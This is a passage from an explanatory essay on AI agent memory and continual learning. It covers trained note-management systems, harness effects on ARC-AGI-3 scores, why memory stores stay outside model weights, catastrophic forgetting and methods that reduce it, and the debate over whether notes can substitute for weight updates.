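Pokémon gives a more vivid comparison because the notes themselves can be read. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. It had mostly copied down what other characters said, and it was still in the second town. At the same step, Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories and had won three gym badges. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as how to beat a dangerous combination of attacks and which wall it had confirmed to be solid. Both models had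 a folder to write in, so the difference in the notes comes from the models. The difference in progress is harder to attribute, because Opus 4.6 is also a better player.

### Training a model to manage its notes

Anthropic does not explain how its models improved at this, but academic researchers have trained the skill directly. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), developers of the earliest systems only asked the model to write notes and gave it no special training. In later systems, reinforcement learning governs some of the memory operations, and in the most recent it governs all of them.

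*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mistake that untrained models make. In one test conversation, Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later session he says he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained model managing the notes treats the second statement as a correction of the first. It deletes two notes about Buddy and adds one about Scout, so the notes no longer show that Andrew has two dogs.

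Yan and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model. The first copy, the memory manager, receives a new piece of information and the related notes, then outputs one of Mem0's four operations and the text of the new note. The second copy answers questions. Software retrieves 60 notes by similarity, and that copy picks out the relevant ones before it answers.

Nobody had to label the correct operations. During training, software applies the manager's operation to the notes, and an answering model with frozen weights then uses them to answer a question. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. The more successful of the two training methods, GRPO, samples several operations for the same input and scores each one against the others:

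*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for operation *i*. Suppose the manager tries all four operations on the news about Scout, and the question is how many dogs Andrew has adopted. Updating the Buddy note and adding a separate note about Scout both preserve the right answer, so each gets a reward of 1. Deleting the Buddy note and doing nothing both get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the first two operations a score of +1 and the other two −1. Training makes operations with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Another term in the formula keeps the model close to its starting point.

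The training set had only 152 questions. The test set had 1,307, all from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that run over many sessions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the results were:

| System | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Score from another model acting as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, without training | 30.41 | 45.68 |
| Memory-R1's design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 |
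| Memory-R1, trained by reward | 45.02 | 62.74 |

Training helped, and the trained system did better on two other benchmarks it was not trained on. But imitating GPT-5 brought most of the same gain, so learning from rewards seems to matter less than having some training for the job. Better note-keeping explains only part of the gain. When Yan and colleagues replaced an untrained answering model with a trained one, the judge's score rose from 47.82 to 62.74, which suggests that much of the improvement came from reading the notes well. LoCoMo conversations also average about 26,000 tokens, which many current models could read in full.

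Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the decision in *Agentic Memory*. They trained a single model to use six tools, three for changing an outside store and three for managing its own context. Each training run has three stages. First, the model has a casual conversation that contains useful facts. The software then wipes the context but keeps the store, and sends the model distracting messages. Finally, it asks a question that depends on the earlier facts, which the model can use only if it saved them in the first stage.

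With the same tools, both models did much better after this training. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33.43% to 41.96% and Qwen3-4B from 45.59% to 54.31%. Before the training, the store had barely helped Qwen3-4B, which scored 43.97% with no memory. On HotpotQA, the question set used for training, Qwen2.5-7B went from saving 0.92 notes per task to 1.64, and it searched its notes slightly less often. Yu and colleagues interpret this as better notes requiring fewer searches. They did not give a model the same amount of training without the memory tools, so some of the gain may come from general practice.

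A learned memory policy can stay outside the language model. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) puts a small learning program beside the model. The program sorts the agent's situation into coarse categories, using signals such as how many steps have passed and whether the agent has just repeated an action, and learns which memory operation tends to work in each category. The learned rule replaces a handwritten one but remains in the scaffold, so the model has not absorbed it.

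Software can also set limits on a model that manages its own notes. In one setup from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the model can add, replace or delete notes, or keep the record of an episode word for word. If the notes exceed a fixed number, the software drops the oldest first, regardless of their importance. A good note can also become faulty as a model keeps rewriting it, as the paper's title indicates.

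### Memory within one run: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A very capable model can still depend on what its scaffold preserves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind it, published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

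The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between moves, it carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this means it also compacts long conversations and preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The comparison is 62.7% against 98.6% at the maximum setting and 35.2% against 96.7% with reasoning turned off. The adapter also cost less, at about $17,300 against $26,100 for the maximum setting.

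OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

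Both of Astra's scores come from the same weights, so the gap is due to what reached the model's context. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise, with entries in the model's own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but they did not make up for the lost reasoning. The model may never have had to learn to write complete notes, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. If so, training Astra to rely on notes alone might close some of the gap. The adapter also changes two things at once, so we cannot tell from the scores how much each contributes.

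The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

These harnesses preserve information only between the moves of one game, so the scores do not measure whether a model can use in one session what it found out in another. They do show that the surrounding storage still matters, even for one of the strongest models available, despite better decisions about what to write down.

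### Why the store stays outside

One reason to keep memory outside the model is capacity. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that memorizes facts in its weights with one that looks them up. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute such as birthplace, and a value such as Germany.

The limit on memorizing follows from counting. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each can have at most 2 to the power of *bP* different settings of its weights. Now take *N* people with *k* attributes each, where the first attribute has *v*₁ possible values, the second *v*₂, and so on. One person can have *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ different records, and the number of possible databases is this product to the power of *N*. Every database needs its own setting of the weights, because a single setting gives the same answers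 each time. Taking logarithms gives

*P* ≥ (*N* / *b*) × (log₂ *v*₁ + log₂ *v*₂ + … + log₂ *v*ₖ)

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of people. A model that looks facts up only has to recognize which attribute a question is about, copy the name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer of at most eight blocks can do this, with a parameter count that depends on the number of attributes but not the number of people.

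They then trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. By the formula, each person takes about 31 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. To recall 95% of the facts, the memorizing models needed roughly 8 more parameters for each additional fact, so they stored about one bit per parameter. For the models with a lookup tool, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models partly memorized the particular database, but with more, they learned the general form of a query and could then use databases they had never seen.

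Memorizing facts caused a related problem in larger models. Houliston and colleagues trained existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 of these facts. The models that memorized them got worse at HellaSwag, a general test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a text, and the smaller models declined the most. Those that learned to use the lookup tool kept almost all of their earlier ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

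Real memory would be messier than these experiments. The formula assumes that every combination of facts is equally possible. When the experimenters made family members share a birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer parameters because they could learn the pattern. The lookup tool also returns the right value for any correctly written query, while an agent searching its own untidy notes may not have the right search terms. Like the tape in Zubić and colleagues' proof, the database moves storage outside the model but doesn't eliminate it.

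Whether this matters in practice depends on the number of users. Suppose an assistant keeps 100 KB of notes on each of a million people, or 8 × 10¹¹ bits in total. Houliston and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the uncompressed notes would fill 400 billion parameters. If compression made them four times smaller, they would still fill 100 billion. The uncompressed notes take up 100 GB on a disk, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

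Limited capacity rules out putting everyone's notes into one model of ordinary size, but it does not rule out storing each person's memory as trained parameters. One user's 100 KB of notes would fill only 400,000 parameters, so a company could train a small add-on for each person and load it when they log in. At 16 bits per parameter, the add-on would take up 800 KB, eight times as much as the notes. It would also be a separate file for each user, kept outside the shared weights, much like a Cartridge.

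Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the notes outside the model. With separate files, software can block one customer's notes from loading in another customer's session. If the notes were stored in shared weights, those weights would process every user's prompt, and only the model's trained behaviour would stop it from revealing one person's address to another. Within a single ChatGPT account, a user can similarly restrict memory to one project, so that chats outside the project cannot refer to conversations inside it.

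Users also need to correct and delete what a system has stored about them. In ChatGPT they can edit the summary or a saved memory, and in some cases they can see which past chat or file contributed to an answer. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT created from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact fully to delete both the chat and the memory, and to remove the fact from the summary, their files and any connected apps where it appears. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original in place, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

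Deleting a saved memory is awkward, but each step removes a record that someone can find. Information in a model's weights has no such record, because training spreads it across many numbers that also serve other purposes. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. If a fact about the user enters a new model's weights this way, deleting the saved memory afterwards does not remove it from the model.

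## Why do a model's weights not change while it works?

Producing text leaves a model's weights as they were, and changing them takes a separate procedure, the weight update. Training software gives the model an example, measures the error in its output against a target, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

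*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

Here *L* is the error, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step.

Developers run many of these updates before release. They train the model first on a huge, mixed body of text and then on smaller sets of examples, a stage called fine-tuning. Then they test the model and freeze it. Further updates are mathematically possible, for example every night on the shop's emails, but developers rarely run them because they may damage what the model already knows and most records of use contain no target to train toward. A model that changes for each user is also expensive to run and needs new tests after every change.

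### How new learning damages old learning

The shop could predict its bread sales with a tiny model that has two weights, *b* for the loaves it sells on any day and *s* for the extra loaves on Saturdays. With *b* = 10 and *s* = 5, the model correctly predicts 10 loaves on a weekday and 15 on a Saturday. Weekday sales then rise to 14, while Saturday sales stay at 15.

The shop trains the model only on its new weekday records. If the error is ½(*b* − 14)², its slope is *b* − 14, which starts at −4. With a step size of 0.5, the first update moves *b* from 10 to 12, the second moves it to 13, and later ones bring it close to 14. The weight *s* stays at 5 because weekday predictions don't use it. But the Saturday prediction also uses *b*, so it rises from 15 to nearly 19, although the records contained no evidence that Saturdays had changed.

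This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. The model could have fit both facts perfectly with *b* = 14 and *s* = 1, and training on weekday and Saturday records together would have found those values. Developers can therefore use replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, to reduce forgetting. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model that keeps learning would have to train again on an ever larger stock of old material.

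Lin and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. By the end, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, had fallen by 89%.

Changing fewer numbers helps a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, with almost 17 million numbers, LoRA can add the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the roughly 131,000 numbers in the thin tables. But the addition still affects every input that passes through the layer, and with LoRA the NaturalQuestions score fell by 71%.

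Lin and colleagues' own method tries to give each fact weights that other knowledge seldom uses. They replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, from which the model reads only a few dozen at a time. Before each update, software gives every slot *i* a score:

score(*i*) = (share of this batch's reads that went to slot *i*) × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)]

*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and *b*ᵢ is how many of them used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches used probably does general work such as handling grammar, so it scores log 1 = 0 however heavily the new fact uses it. For a slot that no batch used, the logarithm is about 6.9. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. In the bread model, this would be like storing the rise in weekday sales in a third weight that Saturday predictions don't use.

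With this method the NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The choice of slots mattered, because updating every slot that the new facts used still caused serious forgetting. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the model with the memory pool started from a higher score and Lin and colleagues trained it with a different optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into steps. They report that this model also forgot less when all the methods used the same optimizer.

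The method requires a model with such a pool. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after their original training, and reports fast learning with little forgetting. The trade-off between learning new material and keeping older knowledge varied by task.

### Staying close to the old model

A model can also forget less if training changes its behaviour only as much as the new task requires. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and software rewards the correct ones. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. As reinforcement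 learning improved the new skill, scores on older tasks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing older abilities, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

To find out why, they built a much smaller network that looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so every even digit is a correct answer to a 2. Suppose that, when shown a 2, the network gives 30% probability to "2", 10% to "4", 10% to the remaining even digits and 50% to odd ones. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and makes the correct ones more likely. The even digits keep their relative proportions and end up at 60%, 20% and 20%. Each of these probabilities has doubled, so the KL divergence of the new answers from the old is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the labels for supervised training were "4" for every even digit, that answer would go from 10%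 to 100%, a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30. Both networks would then be perfect at the task, but the second would have diverged more than three times as far from its original answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the smallest such divergence of any perfect solution. They also found that divergence predicts forgetting. Their small network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing. The divergence on the digit task, measured from the old answers to the new, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of that ability the network lost. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

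The reward seems to matter less than the answers the model trains on. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when *RL's Razor* used the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation depending on the measure. This fits with Lin and colleagues' result if the damage depends mainly on which weights change and what else uses them. But nobody has yet explained why a shift in behaviour on a new task should harm old ones, and *RL's Razor* leaves open whether the relationship holds in frontier models.

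### Where would the target come from?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and everyday use rarely provides one. If the shopkeeper closes the window after the agent places an order, the record doesn't show whether the order was right. Even a thank-you is weak evidence, because she may send it days before the delivery fails to arrive. Training on every record would therefore teach the model to repeat its mistakes as well as its successes.

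Self-distillation replaces the reward with a demonstration. In the version described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the student and teacher are copies of the same model. The student is given only a question and writes an answer. The teacher is given the question and an expert's answer, and calculates probabilities for every token the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student learns to do without a demonstration what the model could already do with one in its context.

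The method depends on the model's ability to learn well from its context. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call for 42% of requests unaided and for all of them when shown a demonstration. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. After learning tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in sequence, the self-distilled model kept all three skills, while the model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began.

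Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also used self-distillation to teach the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which it had not seen in training. It then got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 100%.

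Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. It did worse with a model of 3 billion parameters, because the model learned too little from the demonstrations. The method also doesn't fully prevent forgetting. A bigger limitation for deployed agents is that it needs expert demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

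Later results were less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) tested SDPO, a closely related method that gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempts. They compared it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Memory-R1 used for managing notes, by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics and 65.7% on science, compared with 44.7% and 56.4% for GRPO. After all four stages, though, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

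One cause was the teacher, which developers often update gradually from the student so that it keeps up with what the student has learned. The student's bad habits then pass into the teacher, which teaches them back to the student. In the version with the fastest-moving teacher, the model's performance collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. SDPO also trains the student on every token, including stray formatting and unnecessary self-checks, while GRPO rewards only the answer as a whole.

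Both methods train on the model's own output, so that alone cannot protect old abilities. The results are still compatible with the main finding of *RL's Razor*, because Wang and colleagues measured more drift in the SDPO models' weights and responses.

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to limit that drift directly in *ISDFT*. If *P* is the student's probability for a token and *T* is the teacher's, their method trains toward a target proportional to *P*^(1−λ) × *T*^λ, where λ sets the teacher's influence. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary self-distillation, and λ = 0 leaves the student unchanged. If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, λ = ½ produces a target of 50% each. The method calculates λ separately for every token, from a set amount of information that the student should take from the teacher.

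Small steps can still add up to a large change, so the method also pulls the student back toward a frozen copy of the original model. Across four models, scores stayed within half a point of the original on 73% of the tests of older abilities, compared with 52% for the best competing method.

In the theoretical paper *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026), Uemura and Suzuki offer a reason why self-distillation can work. They model reasoning as a walk through a graph, in which easy steps connect restatements of the same idea and hard steps connect different ideas. They prove that if the teacher gets a hint listing only the hard steps, training changes only the parameters for choices at the points where those steps begin. Supervised fine-tuning on a complete solution changes the parameters at every point along the path, so it can overwrite easy steps that an earlier task needed.

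The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that different tasks can conflict only over easy steps, which self-distillation leaves alone, and that the model can already do the easy steps and find where the hard ones begin. It also assumes that the hints are always correct, so the theory doesn't cover the unreliable tokens and drifting teachers that Wang and colleagues blame for their failures.

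### Twenty facts in a row

A deployed agent would receive new facts one at a time and have to keep the early ones as later ones arrived. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One fact concerned a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA addition and merged it into the weights before starting on the next, so each update began from a model that the earlier ones had changed.

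They tested the model on questions that had not appeared in training. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion. Lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the fact without drawing the conclusion, so the gap between the two scores measures how often the model could recite the fact but not use it.

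Repeated-statement training showed the model the same sentence in two formats. Varied-example training used 24 texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on a single fact, the gap between lenient and strict scores was 26 to 28 points with repetition and 3 or 4 with varied examples. The pattern was the same in an 8-billion-parameter model and when training changed all of the smaller model's weights. Repeating the sentence for eight times as many steps did not help the model use the fact.

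After the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested the model on the first nineteen. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly under strict grading.

| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
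| Varied examples | 46% |

On a second set of invented facts, training on repetition scored 2.9% and training on varied examples scored 36.8%. Distillation worked better on the student's own answers than on the teacher's, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but it still did worse than supervised training on varied examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found the opposite order with their disaster articles. They used a larger model and did not write the facts in one by one, so the two results don't directly conflict.

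Whether the model retained a fact depended mostly on how it learned later facts. O'Neill and colleagues separately tested this by adding one fact to a model, then ten more. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When they came as varied examples, it correctly answered 44% to 48%. The researchers also tried forcing each LoRA addition to change the model in a different direction from earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between additions, but accuracy on questions that required using a fact was 46.7% with the constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

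The model did not always lose a forgotten fact completely. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. It still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before training, and typically kept 69% of the increase. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones. However, the evidence that the model retained these facts comes from the probability of one sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the right answers could be recovered.

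The updates also made the model worse at other tasks. Even with the best method in the comparison, which used varied examples, updating the model with twenty facts lowered its average score on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format from 81.0% to 62.3%. The updated model could still use facts in its prompt. It correctly answered 77% of the questions that required using a fact when the experimenters put that fact back in the prompt, compared with about 46% when it had to rely on its weights.

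These results may be worse than an ordinary agent would get. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, whereas a new delivery day contradicts very little. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the updates may explain part of the difference between the two. But the stream contained only twenty facts, and a shop could easily produce that many in a week.

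### Models that update themselves as they read

The methods described so far add learning to a model designed to stay fixed. Google researchers have also designed models in which one part changes during use. *Titans* (2025) combines attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. As the model reads, it updates only this network's weights.

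A simple version of such a memory is a table of numbers *M*. For each piece of text, the model produces a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v* to store under it. One common update, which *Nested Learning* (2025) discusses along with many variants, is

*M* ← *M* − *η*(*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

*Mk* is what the memory currently returns for that key. The further it is from *v*, the larger the update, and if the two already match, nothing changes. This is why descriptions of Titans call the rule "surprise-driven". Forgetting can happen here too, because storing something under *k*₁ can change what the memory returns for another key *k*₂. For keys of length 1, the change is proportional to their overlap, *k*₁ · *k*₂, so an overlap of 0.5 adds half of the correction to the old entry and an overlap of zero leaves it unchanged. Titans uses a deeper network than this table and lets old content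 fade at a rate that the model learned in training.

*Titans* reports that the design scales to contexts of more than 2 million tokens. Its largest model had 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens, which is tiny by commercial standards. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

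Nested Learning, from the same research group, goes further with a design called Hope. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the weights persist but never change during use. Hope adds layers that update at rates between these two, some after short stretches of text and others much less often. The fast layers are meant to pick up new material, and the slower ones to retain it after the fast layers have replaced it.

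In one experiment, the researchers added these layers to an existing Llama 3 model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn to translate two languages from material in its context, first Manchu, a nearly extinct language of northeastern China, and then Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak in Indonesian Papua. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its ability to translate Manchu after it studied Kalamang. Each added level of memory restored some of that ability, and with three levels the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

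This is promising evidence that layers that update at different speeds can reduce forgetting, but a sequence of two languages is very short compared with months of work. The test also doesn't show that the learning would last into a new session. To make it last, someone would have to save the changed weights in a file for that user, like a Cartridge, and load it in the next session.

### The cost of serving and testing changed weights

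Companies reduce the cost of running a model by processing many users' requests together. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can serve a whole batch of users. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB, which a chip that reads 3,000 GB per second can read in about 5 milliseconds. That reading can serve 32 users who share the weights, but if each user had a personal copy, the chip would have to read 512 GB for each step, which would take about 170 milliseconds. The copies would also need far more memory than a single chip has.

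Personal LoRA additions would greatly reduce this cost. If each were 1% of the size of the model, 32 of them would add about 5 GB to the 16 GB of shared weights. The software would have to apply the right addition to each user's request, but the chip could still batch most of the work. The personal memory in Titans is also much smaller than the full model, though updating it takes extra computation and each user needs a separate state. Serving costs are therefore a strong argument against giving everyone a complete personal model, but a much weaker one against small personal additions.

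Updating the weights also takes extra computation and memory, because the software must calculate slopes as well as outputs, and most optimizers keep running averages of past slopes. *Nested Learning* points out that a model may learn new abilities less well if developers resume training without these averages.

Even small additions need testing, because an update can harm abilities that seem unrelated to it. The twenty-fact experiment lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that the worst damage was often to tasks moderately similar to the new one. After SDPO training on mathematics, for example, the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7%, while a coding score rose slightly. A developer who checked only the new task would have missed the loss. *RL's Razor* proposes measuring divergence on the new task as a warning sign.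 This takes little effort, but it left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained in the language models.

A company that releases one model can test it thoroughly once. If it updated a personal model every day for each of a million users, it would have a million new models to test every day. It would have to test them for safety as well as ability, since training can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows.

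As of early October 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a model whose weights change for each user as they work. The nearest case is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a programming editor. Cursor says it retrains Composer with reinforcement learning on data from real use and can release new weights as often as every five hours.

Cursor avoids several of the obstacles. Programming provides better feedback than most work, because software can check whether a program runs and whether the user kept the change. All users share the same weights, so Cursor can process their requests in batches and has only one new version to test at a time. But the weights stay fixed between releases. Training on many people's sessions is also a poor way to store one person's facts, so those still have to go into notes.

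## Can written notes and long contexts replace learning in the weights?

Notes can give an agent facts that arose after training, such as a new delivery day. Researchers disagree about whether notes can also make it better at its work, as months of practice improve a new employee. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the largest gaps between people and AI. Part of the disagreement is over what would count as a solution, because an agent can improve from month to month while its weights stay the same.

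Suppose an AI assistant is in its sixth month at a small importing firm, where it orders stock, checks contracts and drafts price quotes. It has a folder of notes, but its weights haven't changed since its first day. Could it now be as good at the job as a person who started the same week?

### The argument for notes

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (June 2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out the optimistic case before disputing it. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

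1. Whatever an assistant has to learn on the job can be put into text.
2. Context windows and storage can hold that text.
3. A capable model can choose what to write down and find it again when it matters.
4. A capable model can use what it reads about as well as what it learned in training.
5. So a capable model with notes and a long context can learn a job without any change to its weights.

Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. As Patel presents their view, optimists propose fitting those six months into the context window. Models need vastly more examples than people do during training, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. An employer needs the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this as developers do more reinforcement learning.

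If the assistant reads and writes 300,000 tokens a day, its full record after six months (125 working days) is 37.5 million tokens, and a context window of 1 million tokens would hold less than 3% of it. If it saves only 1,000 tokens of lessons a day, its notes total 125,000 tokens, which fit easily. It can leave longer documents on the disk and open them when needed. Whether notes can replace learning in the weights therefore depends much more on whether the model picks the right 1,000 tokens each day, and whether reading them is as good as having learned them, than on storage.

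Choosing what to write in the notes is difficult because the model has to predict what a fresh run of itself would not know. Yu and colleagues trained models to use memory tools, and their results suggest that models can get better at this. Like Yu and colleagues' work, most current research treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, as Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*.

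### The argument for changing the weights

The opposing argument starts from what skill is:

1. Much of the skill in a job is a way of handling new cases, which people develop through experience.
2. An agent with fixed weights handles a new case as it would have on its first day, except for what its context adds.
3. Text in the context cannot add this kind of skill, at least when the skill rests on many new ideas that build on one another.
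4. So an agent can gain such skill only if its experience is compressed into its weights.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, call an agent in this position a frozen novice. They borrow the idea from a 1981 study in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principles, such as conservation of energy. The experts had reorganized what they knew, and Xu and colleagues argue that accumulating notes does not reorganize what a model knows. They compare the notes to a diary, which helps only if its owner thinks to consult it.

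They don't deny that a frozen model can reason well about what it reads, or that a rule written in a note can apply to new cases. Their narrower claim about the weights is that the model loses the ability if someone removes the note. That is true by definition, but it matters little to a firm that keeps its notes. The firm should care only if an agent with notes performs worse than one with updated weights.

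Patel doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if they have to pass notes from session to session. In his example, a student who has never played the saxophone tries to play it, fails, and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries in turn. The example works because playing an instrument is a physical skill that text conveys badly. An AI office assistant is in a better position than the students because its training already covered contracts and invoices, and much of what it lacks is specific to the firm.

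### Feedback that cannot be replayed

Patel's main objection in the June essay is about where skill could come from if the weights are fixed at release. He argues that reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run thousands of attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Programming allows this because each attempt gets an identical copy of the files. Website tasks are as easy to check but harder to repeat, since a shop such as Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers therefore have to build copies of the sites, which Patel thinks is an underrated reason why progress on computer use has been slow. Better coding models could soon build these copies, but nobody can copy a court case, an election or a new business. The result may arrive years later, and developers can't rerun events to find out which decision caused it.

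Developers are betting that training on repeatable tasks will also produce models that learn quickly in these other settings. Patel treats this as an open question. He points to a remark by Amodei that models can get worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on. Patel thinks this may mean that practice on short tasks doesn't fully transfer to long ones, though he admits he could be reading too much into the remark.

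This objection supports weight updates less than it first appears to, because an agent that gets little feedback must learn a lot from a few examples. Patel himself stresses how many examples models need in training, while a single demonstration in the context can be enough for a model to follow it. Scarce feedback is therefore a reason to want better learning methods of any kind, and with today's methods it may favour notes.

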